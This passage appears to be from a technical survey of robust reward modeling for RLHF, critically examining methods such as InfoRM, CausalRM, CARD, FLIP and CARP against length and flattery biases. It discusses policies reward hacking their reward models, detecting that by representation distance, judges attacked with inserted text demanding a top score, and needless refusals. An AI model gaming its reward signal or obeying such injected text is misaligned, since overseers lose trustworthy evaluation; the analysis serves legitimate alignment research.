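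A feature survives this penalty if it predicts the labels well enough, whether or not it is relevant to quality. Suppose length is the only thing that predicts the labels and the longer response wins a share $p$ of the pairs. By the strong data processing inequality, each nat $S$ carries about which response is longer then lowers the preference loss by at most $(2p-1)^2$ nats, which is 0.04 when the longer response wins 60% of pairs and 0.36 when it wins 80%. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, encoding length adds more to the penalty than it removes from the preference loss in the 60% case, but it may lower the total loss in the 80% case. By the same calculation, compression would also discard a sign of factual accuracy that picks the winner 60% of the time.

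Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a simulated annotator, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that labelled the training pairs and later judged the results. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, flipping 25% of them in one version, and then used these models to train policies with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's reward kept rising while the annotator's scores eventually fell, but with InfoRM both kept rising. Flipped labels are random errors, so this is good evidence that compression resists noise. The test cannot show whether compression removes a feature that the labels consistently favour, because if the annotator preferred longer responses, that preference would count as true quality.

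In a test with real preference data, GPT-4 compared how policies trained with each reward model responded to prompts asking for help. The InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a drift penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

The 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested the reward models directly, using four base models. InfoRM improved RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points but RM-Bench accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2. Of the two benchmarks, only RM-Bench varies style, so compression probably did not remove most of the models' sensitivity to it.

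Compression can also discard information the reward model needs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tested InfoRM on mathematics problems, at its recommended compression weight of 0.1, by replacing only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one. InfoRM's score fell in 29.1% of cases, against 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. After PPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks outside the training distribution was 49.9% with InfoRM and 83.1% with the ordinary model, partly because the InfoRM policy often left out the required final answer. The paper proposes a competing method, and a lower weight might have worked better for InfoRM.

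### Detecting reward hacking by distance

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores with answers that people would not prefer. Miao and colleagues noticed that such answers tend to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's compressed representation. For their first measure, they grouped a trained policy's answers into clusters and added up each cluster's distance from the nearest answer by the starting model, weighting each distance by the cluster's size.

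The 2025 extension replaces this with the Mahalanobis distance of each answer from the starting model's answers:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the answer's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the starting model's answers. The covariance accounts for how much these answers vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is about 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. An answer 0.5 from the mean is unremarkable on the first axis but five standard deviations out on the second.

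If ordinary answers roughly follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each answer a p-value. The method flags answers with a p-value below 0.01, and the share flagged measures how severe the hacking is. To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were overcautious, missed the request or repeated themselves. The hacked answers had much larger distances than the policy's normal ones. In an ordinary reward model's activations, outliers did not reliably match the hacked answers.

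The distance can also be subtracted from the reward as a penalty during reinforcement learning, giving $r - \gamma D_M$. This helped most on prompts that test harmlessness, where InfoRM alone did not prevent hacking. With Llama3-8B, the InfoRM policy won 25.1% of comparisons on these prompts and lost 27.3% against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a drift penalty. Adding the distance penalty changed this to 42.1% wins and 18.8% losses.

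Distance measures how unusual an answer is, so it can flag a good but novel answer and miss mild, familiar padding. The comparison also needs a starting model whose answers are acceptable, because padding will count as ordinary if that model already pads its answers.

### Learning a part to keep and a part to discard

InfoRM has no separate place for the information it rejects. CausalRM, the method proposed in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, adds one. It turns the activations into "causal" factors $z^c$, which feed the score, and "non-causal" factors $z^{nc}$, which do not. Training minimises

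$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathrm{KL}(z^{nc}) - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, computed from $z^c$ alone.
- The two KL terms charge for information in each part, as in InfoRM.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding the original activations from both parts together, so information dropped from one part has to appear in the other.
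- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an extra head, the adversary, that tries to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$. The adversary learns to lower this loss, while the rest of the model learns to raise it by removing useful clues from $z^{nc}$.

CausalRM is trained using only preference labels. In mathematics, it responded much more strongly than InfoRM to whether the final answer was correct. Making the answer wrong lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases. After PPO with CausalRM, accuracy on the five outside benchmarks was 89.6%, about a point above the next best method.

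The researchers also sorted correct solutions into groups by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, which explicitly targets length. These averages also pool scores across problems, so they don't rule out a length bias within each problem.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, split the representation without using preference labels. Their method, CARD, first trains an encoder to represent each text as two parts from which a decoder can rebuild it. A penalty makes the part to be kept independent of a surrogate, a known variable that stands for the unwanted feature. A reward model then learns preferences from the kept part. Ng and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure recovers all the information independent of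 the surrogate and nothing else, if changes in the surrogate affect the unwanted factors strongly enough.

A second theorem replaces the surrogate with several labellers. Suppose one labeller rewards correctness, length and bold text, another rewards correctness, length and politeness, and a third rewards correctness and humour. The method keeps only correctness, because it is the only factor all three reward. Without the third labeller, it would keep length too. The theorem assumes that every labeller responds to all the relevant factors, that no spurious factor influences every labeller, that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, and that the labellers' weights vary enough.

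All the experiments used a known surrogate and fairly small models. In one, users suggested an answer to a question, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly with correct responses during training. Ng and colleagues then varied how often this pattern held in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy across these tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The labeller version still needs to be tested on real preferences.

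### When the unwanted feature predicts the labels

A representation selected because it predicts the labels can keep length whenever length predicts them. CausalRM's adversary may make this worse. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it, so training removes length from the discarded part. The reconstruction term requires the representation to retain length, so it has to be in the part used to compute the score. Only the penalty on information in that part discourages this, and its weight is 0.001. By the calculation for InfoRM, that weight is too low to rule out length even if the longer response wins only 52% of pairs.

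The methods differ in the assumption they rely on to escape this problem.

| Method | Information needed besides preference labels | Assumption under which length is discarded |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, bias fitting | Length of each response | Length has no bearing on quality |
| DIR | Which response in each pair is longer | Length has no bearing on quality |
| InfoRM | None | Length predicts the labels too weakly to be worth encoding |
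| CausalRM | None in training | Its theorem requires several environments in which spurious factors vary |
| CARD with a surrogate | The feature's value for each text | No relevant quality varies with length |
| CARD with several labellers | Who gave each label | At least one labeller ignores length |

CausalRM's theorem shows that the relevant factors can be recovered if the data come from several environments, such as one website whose users prefer long answers and another whose users don't. The theorem also requires the kept part to have the same distribution in every environment. Training does not separate the data into environments or enforce this condition, so the theorem does not cover the models in the experiments.

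Those models nevertheless did well on a test of this problem. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. CausalRM reached 70.6%, compared with 66.7% for a version of ODIN adapted to target the phrase.

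The loss function does not explain this result, because relying on the phrase would have lowered the preference loss. Removing both KL terms cut CausalRM's accuracy to 46.0%, so compression contributed even though those terms had small weights. The result is encouraging, but success with a fixed opening phrase doesn't guarantee success with length, which varies continuously and overlaps with real quality.

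Giving the model a label for the spurious feature may help less than one would expect. Li and colleagues added an agreeing phrase to 40% of their training data, in the chosen response 70% of the time. When they added it to the rejected responses in the test data, accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model, 87.2% for InfoRM and 88.6% for DIR. InfoRM achieved most of DIR's improvement without a label for the phrase.

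Like score corrections, methods that name the feature can remove real quality that varies with it. In another of Ng and colleagues' experiments, positive shoe reviews in the training data were associated with mentions of colour and negative ones with mentions of size. A representation independent of colour and size would then also exclude sentiment, which the reward model had to judge. This may be why CARD's worst accuracy was only 60%, though the ordinary model's was 31%.

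### Why filtering is not grounding

All of these methods filter information, but none requires the score to depend on the prompt. InfoRM's compression may even discourage this dependence, because the prompt is part of $X$ and encoding information about it is penalized as much as encoding a detail of the response. If a careful tone is enough to pick the winner in most training pairs, a representation that records only tone predicts the labels well with a small penalty. Adding what the question was about would increase the penalty and improve the predictions only slightly.

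CausalRM can also leave information about the prompt in the discarded part. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the prompt alone never predicts which one wins, and the adversary creates no pressure to remove that information. The reconstruction term doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the information to be in one of the two parts. It reconstructs the model's activations, unlike methods that score a response by how well the prompt can be recovered from it.

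Adding training pairs in which a response written for another prompt loses, as RRM does, would change what compression keeps. The labels in those pairs depend on whether a response fits its prompt, so a representation would have to encode something about both to predict them well. If the added pairs also balanced length, length would predict the labels less well, so encoding it would be less useful. Compression would still keep only as much about the prompt as the labels required. If recognising the topic were enough to pick the winner, compression could discard whether the response answered the question.

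## Scoring a response by how well the prompt can be recovered from it

One way to measure whether a response fits its prompt is to hide the prompt and try to reconstruct it from the response. A good answer about removing limescale from a kettle mentions vinegar, boiling and rinsing, so a reader could guess roughly what the user asked. A reader couldn't do this with "Great question! There are several factors to consider," because it could be a reply to almost any question.

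Several methods use this idea to rank answers directly. CARP, which Lu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses it to train a reward model. It is probably the clearest example of grounding through a loss function, and its mathematics is nearly the same as that of a length penalty.

### Guessing the question from the answer

Bayes' theorem explains the appeal. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

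$$\log P(x \mid y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y) + \log P(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so ranking responses by how probable they make the prompt is the same as ranking them by how much more probable each one is under this prompt than in general. A stock opening phrase is likely under almost any prompt, so it raises the first two terms on the right about equally and cancels out without anyone having to name it.

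Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained a language model that reads text from right to left, so it can directly estimate $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the prompt given the response. They combined this estimate with an ordinary model's $P(y \mid x)$ to choose among candidate solutions, which improved results by up to 6.6% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, two mathematics competitions. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) had already used models that score in this direction to rerank answers to open-ended questions.

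*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) presents FLIP, a method that needs no special model. A small language model is given only the response and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The score is the word overlap between this inferred instruction and the real one. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and choosing at random scores 25%.

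| Part of RewardBench 2 | FLIP | Best of three ways of asking the same models to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 59.6% | 27.3% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 23.3% | 18.0% |

Recovering the prompt from a response works well for detecting off-topic answers but very poorly for detecting wrong ones. A solution with an arithmetic error, for example, still looks like a solution to the same problem. Factual errors do sometimes change the apparent question. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, answering "pandas" to a question about the animal that symbolises the United States made the question look like one about China.

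FLIP was nevertheless a useful reward for reinforcement learning. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6 or 64.9, depending on the size of the scoring model. When the same scoring models judged answers directly, the average rose to 63.5 or 64.1. A response can exploit FLIP by restating the prompt. FLIP lost accuracy when Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a rejected response, but it still did better than the direct judges did when attacked with text telling them to give the top score.

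Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt-recovery measure can favour an answer that is on topic but false. CARP is less exposed to this problem because it keeps human preference labels alongside the measure and relies on them for factuality.

### How CARP measures fit

CARP's causal graph puts two hidden causes behind every response. The prompt's intent, $w$, shapes both the prompt and what a response has to be about. The artifacts, $z$, are everything in the response that has nothing to do with the prompt, such as padding or flattery. Human labels can reflect both, which is how an ordinary reward model learns to reward artifacts. In the mathematical version, a response's embedding (the list of numbers by which a language model represents it) is a sum of the two influences:

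$$e_y = f(w) + g(z)$$

CARP tries to recover the part that comes from $w$ with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Sun and colleagues used to find markdown features. The autoencoder's features tend to correspond to recognisable topics or styles, so a simple model can use some and ignore others.

The measurement has three steps:

1. Take the response's activations from layer 14 of Llama-3-8B and convert them to sparse features $u(y)$, keeping only the largest.
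2. Apply a linear decoder, a matrix $L$ and an offset $b$, to predict the prompt's embedding $e_x$ from these features.
3. Measure how far the prediction is from the true embedding.

The result is the Semantic Alignment Score:

$$\mathrm{SAS}(x,y) = \mathrm{error}\big(e_x,\; L\,u(y) + b\big)$$

A lower SAS means a closer fit, despite the name. The sparse autoencoder is EleutherAI's public *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, so only the decoder needs training. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder to minimise mean squared error on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, then froze it.

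### Why several responses per prompt should cancel style

All four responses to a prompt have the same target, the embedding of that prompt. Suppose four answers to a question about photosynthesis all have the value 1 on a photosynthesis feature, while their values on an enthusiasm feature differ from the average by 2, 0, −1 and −1. A decoder that uses only the photosynthesis feature can predict the target equally well from all four. If it also gave enthusiasm a weight of 0.5, its predictions would shift by 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. These shifts would add 1.5 to the total squared error, because the target is the same for all four. Least squares therefore favours features that the responses share.

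Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about the learned decoder. The first shows that, given enough examples, the decoder is close with high probability to an ideal one fitted to responses that contain no artifacts. The remaining difference depends on sampling error and on how often artifacts change which features are large enough to keep. The second shows that, for a new response, the reconstructed prompt should be close to what the ideal decoder would produce from the intent alone, with an additional error that grows with the size of the artifacts.

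The main assumptions are that

- artifacts are independent of intent and average out to a constant,
- very large artifacts are rare,
- the features kept for a given intent are clearly larger than the ones dropped,
- no feature is redundant, in the sense that the others determine it exactly.

The independence assumption is the most doubtful. The offset $b$ absorbs a habit that appears in every response to every prompt, but not one that varies with the type of question. If answers to requests for advice usually come as bullet points, bullet points help the decoder recognise such requests, and a good answer in plain paragraphs will get a worse SAS.

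Language models could make this worse by writing alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models' answers to open-ended prompts overlap heavily, sometimes word for word, and that their metaphors about time mostly fall into two groups. Responses from four different models may therefore share more style than responses from four independent writers would. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the two-group finding and finds that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Even among same-prompt answers that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceed the similarity threshold used in the earlier work. CARP's decoder is supposed to pick up similarity that comes from the prompt, so it is hard to say how much of a problem shared style remains.

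The theorems also need more data than the experiment had. According to EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the autoencoder has an expansion factor of 32. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so there are 131,072 features, and the decoder was trained on 80,000 responses. With fewer examples than features, the least-squares solution in the theorem is not even unique. The bound on how often artifacts change the selected features is

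$$p_{\text{flip}} \le 2m\, e^{-\delta^2/8\sigma^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the margin between kept and dropped features, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the artifacts. With $m$ = 131,072, getting this below 1% requires a margin nearly 12 times the scale of the artifacts. That seems unlikely for real text, where the last feature kept and the first one dropped can be almost the same size.

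The decoder may still work in practice, since a method can work well outside the conditions of its proof, but the evidence for CARP has to come from its experiments.

### What the decoder tests measured

The decoder tests used 300 preference pairs from RewardBench 2, covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. One test compared each chosen response with a longer or more flattering rewrite that kept the same content. The decoder passed if the original had the lower SAS. The other test compared the chosen response with the rejected one.

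| Decoder | Original beats rewrite | Chosen beats rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples | 79.3% | 48.3% |
| 80,000 examples | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| 20,000 prompts, four responses each | 87.7% | 48.7% |
| Same data, without the sparse autoencoder | 74.7% | 60.0% |

The extra responses seem to help more than extra examples, although the difference between 83.3% and 87.7% is only 13 pairs, and the larger unaugmented set did better on mathematics (98% against 93%). The theory doesn't predict an advantage for extra responses, since its detailed error bound gives a slightly better guarantee when a fixed total of 80,000 responses each come from a different prompt.

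A more serious difficulty is that the 87.7% result is in tension with the theorems. If the decoder ignored artifacts, an original and a padded rewrite with the same content would give the same reconstruction and the same SAS, and the test would come out near 50%. The decoder passes because padding and flattery disturb the reconstruction. That sensitivity is useful for penalizing padding, but it is the leftover error that the theorems are meant to bound, not the signal they isolate.

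The test may also be close to the training data. The rewriting prompt that Lu and colleagues include with their description of data augmentation allows compliments, polite preambles and extra sentences, much the same changes as in the test. If the four responses per prompt included rewrites like these, the decoder's developers had effectively chosen length and flattery as the styles to vary. CARP would then depend more on a list of unwanted features than its description suggests.

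Lu and colleagues present the measure's 48.7% accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses as an advantage. An ordinary reward model inherits the labellers' biases because it learns from their choices. A measure that agrees with those choices only about half the time cannot simply be copying them, so it can add something the labels lack.

That is a fair argument, but if people generally prefer responses that answer the question, a good measure of fit should agree with them somewhat more than half the time. An accuracy of 48.7% on 300 pairs is what we would expect from a measure with no information about which of two real responses is better. Perhaps both responses in most pairs are on topic, so fit doesn't separate them. In that case, SAS is mainly useful for detecting padding and topic drift, and helps little on the pairs that reward models most need to get right.

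This choice of target looks stranger given that the version without the sparse autoencoder agreed with people 60% of the time, well above chance for 300 pairs. Lu and colleagues count this against it because their goal for that column is 50%. Some of that agreement may come from artifacts that people liked, and some may come from real fit, but the test can't separate the two.

Lu and colleagues also report that SAS has almost no correlation with response length ($r$ = 0.0095). They say they used 100 responses, in which case the true correlation could be as large as about 0.2 in either direction, though their p-value of 0.76 fits a sample of about 1,000 better. Even if the true correlation were zero, padding could still strongly affect scores among responses to the same prompt, for the same reason that pooled correlations misled researchers about score calibration.

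### Adding SAS to the loss

CARP changes the Bradley–Terry loss by adding the difference in SAS to the difference in scores. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big] + k\big[\mathrm{SAS}(x,y_c) - \mathrm{SAS}(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The constant $k$ sets how much SAS affects the loss, and $k = 0$ gives ordinary training. When the chosen response fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the second bracket is negative and raises the loss. The reward model then has to give the chosen response a larger lead in score to reach the same loss.

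The size of each update is proportional to one minus the sigmoid. Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher.

| Which response fits the prompt better | SAS term | Relative size of update |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −1 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.27 |
| Rejected | +1 | 0.12 |

The model learns more from pairs in which the label agrees with SAS than from pairs in which they conflict. Lu and colleagues reason that a conflict may mean an artifact swayed the labeller. It may also mean that the labeller noticed a mistake in an on-topic response.

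### How the reward models performed

Lu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B as reward models on about 70,000 pairs. They compared CARP with ordinary training and with RRM, which adds pairs containing responses to other prompts. Training omits the SAS term for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the total, mainly to protect accuracy on safety prompts.

| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | CARP |
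|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Chat | 97.77% | 96.37% | 96.93% |
| 2B, Chat Hard | 54.82% | 57.24% | 58.99% |
| 2B, Reasoning | 66.18% | 79.52% | 71.56% |
| 2B, all pairs (weighted) | 72.46% | 75.51% | 74.54% |
| 9B, Chat | 96.37% | 97.21% | 94.69% |
| 9B, Chat Hard | 63.37% | 67.98% | 68.86% |
| 9B, Reasoning | 82.88% | 91.40% | 89.87% |
| 9B, all pairs (weighted) | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

CARP clearly beats ordinary training on this benchmark. At 9B it gains 3.6 points, or more than 100 of the 2,985 trios, most of them in reasoning. It does not clearly beat RRM, which is a point ahead at 2B. At 9B CARP leads RRM by 0.9 points, but that lead comes from safety prompts, where RRM does badly. The only other category where CARP leads at 9B is Chat Hard.

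The setup of the comparison also favours CARP. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its results on RewardBench, the same benchmark they report, but ran RRM at its original recommended settings. They also had to modify RRM, whose tied pairs don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, by penalising the squared difference between the two scores. The choice of $k$ matters, because at $k$ = 4,000 CARP was slightly worse than ordinary training at both model sizes (83.04% against 83.22% at 9B), and weighted accuracy then rose with every increase up to 64,000, the largest value tested.

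The effect on a language model's output was small. In a best-of-8 test on AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, the plain win rate stayed at 40.99%, and the average answer shrank from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. Changing only the requested length can shift the length-controlled win rate by at least as much as this 1.6-point gain. RRM gained over 20 points in a best-of-64 test, though with different models and far more candidates.

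The most direct evidence about bias comes from Lu and colleagues' rewrites of chosen responses: a longer version with the same content, a shortened version of that one, and another long version that drifted slightly off topic.

| Test | Ordinary, 2B | CARP, 2B | Ordinary, 9B | CARP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long against shortened (50% is neutral) | 29.8% | 48.2% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Long and on topic beats long and drifting | 39.8% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

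The first row most likely means that the ordinary 9B model scored the longer version higher about three times in four, and that CARP removed this preference. On that reading, CARP has no overall preference for either length, but it may still score the two versions very differently on individual prompts. A model that strongly preferred the long version on half the prompts and the short version on the other half would get the same result.

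The second row mixes topic with length. In the example that Lu and colleagues print, the drifting version is much longer than the one on topic. A model that stopped rewarding length would therefore improve on this test even if it were no better at detecting drift. The 9B model's 64.2% is above chance, so it probably detects drift to some extent, but it misses drift more than a third of the time.

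These tests of the reward model cover only length and drift. Flattery appeared in the decoder test, but Lu and colleagues did not check whether the finished reward models score flattering rewrites lower. Nor did they measure hedging, markdown, exclamation marks or a preference for a particular language model's style. A reward model that no longer favors length could have started favoring any of these features instead. Grounding should suppress features nobody listed, but that main advantage remains untested here.

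### The same form as a length penalty

Lu and colleagues include a short proof, their Proposition 1, that says exactly what the new loss does to the score. It takes only a change of variable. Define

$$f(x,y) = r(x,y) + k\,\mathrm{SAS}(x,y)$$

The expression inside the sigmoid then becomes $f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)$, so CARP's loss for $r$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for $f$. Because the decoder is frozen, SAS is a fixed function, and every choice of $r$ corresponds to exactly one choice of $f$. The best $f$ is therefore whatever ordinary training would have found. Solving for $r$ gives

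$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k\,\mathrm{SAS}(x,y)$$

This holds up to an offset for each prompt, as with any Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the answer and that training finds it.

At the optimum, then, CARP is an ordinary reward model with a penalty subtracted. The fixed length penalty in the tests of score calibration has the same form, with 0.001 in place of $k$ and the number of characters in place of SAS. The match extends to training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length term to the DPO loss:

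$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big] + \alpha\big[|y_c| - |y_r|\big]\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score implied by the language model's own probabilities, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Replacing $\alpha|y|$ with $k\,\mathrm{SAS}$ gives CARP's loss. Park and colleagues derive the same consequence, that the optimum is the original reward minus $\alpha|y|$, and describe the same shift toward larger updates from pairs in which the shorter answer won. On a dialogue dataset, language models trained this way won nearly 20% more comparisons than standard DPO models whose answers had the same average length.

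So a method that names a feature to remove and a method that grounds the score in the prompt can be the same procedure applied to different quantities. Unlike token count, SAS depends on the prompt. In the "armed robbery" example from RMGAP, it could in principle penalise the terse definition under one prompt and the long one under the other, which no fixed length penalty can do. The published tests don't address whether a linear decoder picks up this kind of request, as opposed to the topic.

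The formula also leaves the whole ordinary score in place, including its reward for length. Suppose a padded answer scores 3 and a concise one 2, and both fit the prompt equally well. Their SAS is the same, so subtracting it leaves the padded answer 1 point ahead. The penalty corrects the ranking only if padding raises SAS, as it did for most of the rewrites in the decoder test. A feature that does not disturb the reconstruction keeps its full reward. Increasing $k$ makes such features matter less relative to fit, but it does the same to everything else in the ordinary score, including correctness.

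If labellers prefer responses that answer the question, $r_{\text{ordinary}}$ already rewards fit to the prompt as much as the labels justify. CARP adds $k$ points per unit of SAS on top, so by construction it matches the training labels less well than the ordinary model does. The extra weight is justified only if the labels undervalue fit as the decoder measures it. Huang and colleagues had to make a comparable assumption, that length carries no quality.

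### The size of the penalty

Proposition 1 also allows a check on the units. Lu and colleagues print an example in which a plain answer about tacos has a SAS of 0.7713 and a gushing rewrite has 0.7767. The difference is 0.0054. At 9B, $k$ is 64,000, so the penalty on the rewrite is larger by

$$64{,}000 \times 0.0054 \approx 346 \text{ points}$$

A 3-point lead already corresponds to a 95% preference, so a penalty of 346 points would overwhelm anything else the reward model had learned about the two answers, such as whether one of them is true.

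Lu and colleagues make $k$ large to amplify the small differences between the SAS distributions of chosen and rejected responses, which are very similar. This explains why $k$ is large but not why it has this particular value, and they do not reconcile the value with the scores in their own example. The printed scores may be on a different scale from the ones used in training, or the taco example may be unusual. But the threshold for dropping extreme cases is 0.005, and if it applies to the difference in SAS, then differences of a few thousandths are common and each thousandth corresponds to 64 points.

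If the penalty really is this large, the trained models cannot be following the formula. Under the formula, SAS would determine almost every comparison. Since SAS picks the chosen response 48.7% of the time, the reward model's accuracy would be close to chance, but it is actually 86.83%.

With terms this large, if the chosen response fits better and the SAS term is −346, the sigmoid is practically zero whatever the reward model does, so the pair produces a full-strength update every time it comes up. If the rejected response fits better, the term is +346, the loss is practically zero, and the pair produces no update. Two passes through the data would not come close to building the score gaps of several hundred points needed to change this. CARP would in effect discard the pairs where SAS disagrees with the label, perhaps half of all pairs, and keep training on the rest at full strength even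 after the reward model had learned them.

That would be a reasonable method, and it would explain the results better than Proposition 1 does. The model would still learn correctness from human labels, but mostly from pairs in which the preferred answer was not the more padded one. The method would be closer to Mao and colleagues' selection of training pairs than to a penalty on the score. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and it depends on training having used the same scale as the example.

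### What training may add beyond the formula

Even with a moderate $k$, a trained reward model may not behave exactly like an ordinary score minus a penalty. The proposition describes a perfect optimum, but real networks have limited capacity and their training stops early. A reward model has to predict SAS from its own activations, so it will probably learn the regular part of SAS, such as the effect of drifting off topic, and miss much of the noise. That could make the trained model better than subtracting the penalty directly.

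In image classification, when some classes have few examples, developers can either shift the trained classifier's outputs in favour of those classes or require larger margins for them during training. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) points out that shifting the outputs leaves the internal representation unchanged, while training with margins can draw the examples of a class closer together. Similarly, adding a SAS term to the loss might lead a reward model to represent the relation between prompt and response more fully, which subtraction after training cannot do.

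*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) earlier applied a similar idea to dataset biases. It trains a main model with its predictions combined with those of a fixed model that predicts from a bias alone, then uses the main model by itself. Because the fixed model already accounts for the bias, training puts little pressure on the main model to learn it. Park and colleagues' length term works this way, as a fixed predictor that favors long answers. CARP reverses the approach, with a fixed term that acts like a predictor favoring responses with a poor fit, so the reward model has to learn a stronger preference for good fit to compensate.

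Training also has the practical advantage that the finished reward model can score responses on its own, whereas subtracting SAS from an existing model's scores means running every response through Llama-3-8B, the sparse autoencoder and the decoder. But subtraction requires no new reward model and lets a developer change $k$ at any time.

Lu and colleagues compare CARP with ordinary training and RRM, so their results can't separate the benefit of measuring fit from the benefit of training with it. One could separate them by subtracting $k\,\mathrm{SAS}$ from the ordinary model's scores, tuning $k$, and checking whether CARP does any better.

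## Cases in which fit to the prompt misleads

Grounding depends on the assumption that spurious features are independent of the prompt. RRM and CARP both build this into their causal graphs. For RRM, Liu and colleagues define an artifact as something that depends only on the two responses in a pair. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that CARP's artifacts are independent of the prompt and its intent. This would make it safe to reward anything in a response that depends on the prompt, but in at least five kinds of case a response can fit its prompt closely and still be the worse one.

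### Refusals

A good refusal departs from what the prompt asks. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and one response gives working instructions while the other is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A reader could guess the question from the instructions, but the refusal could be a reply to many other requests. SAS, CARP's measure of how badly a response predicts its prompt, should therefore penalise the refusal. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP may do worse than an ordinary reward model on safety for this reason, and their RewardBench results are consistent with this.

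| RewardBench safety accuracy | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.24% | 89.73% |
| CARP, k = 4,000 | 81.62% | 89.59% |
| CARP, k = 16,000 | 79.73% | 89.32% |
| CARP, k = 32,000 | 79.05% (main result) | 89.50% |
| CARP, k = 64,000 | 77.43% | 88.24% (main result) |
| RRM | 68.92% | 80.95% |

At 2B, safety accuracy falls with every increase in $k$, the weight on SAS. At 9B, it barely changes until the last increase, when it falls by 1.5 points, which could be chance. The larger model may be better at learning from the labels when to refuse.

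RRM loses far more, and its labelling rule may be one reason. Suppose the rejected response to the email question is the set of instructions, and RRM borrows a stock refusal from a question about forging prescriptions. RRM labels the prompt's own response the winner, so the instructions beat a refusal that would have been a good answer. The filter would tend to keep this pair, because an ordinary reward model that prefers refusals disagrees with the label. The damage depends on how many stock refusals the data contain. Some of the loss may also come from the changes that Lu and colleagues made to adapt RRM to a Bradley–Terry model.

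Safety also depends partly on the response alone. Instructions for a break-in are harmful whatever the prompt was, so a safety label partly rewards the kind of prompt-independent quality that grounding tends to suppress.

A length penalty helps with the email question by accident, because refusals are short. At 0.001 points per character, it shifts the comparison between a 1,500-character set of instructions and a 40-character refusal by 1.46 points towards the refusal. It does the same when someone asks how to kill a Python process, where refusing is needless. Using an activation projection to remove a direction for refusal would also treat necessary and needless refusals alike.

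RMGAP, which tests whether rankings change with the prompt, can't show whether grounded models handle refusals well. Zhou and Li needed responses that varied in style, so they used only harmless prompts from one of their safety sources and filtered out standard refusal phrases.

### What CARP's threshold does

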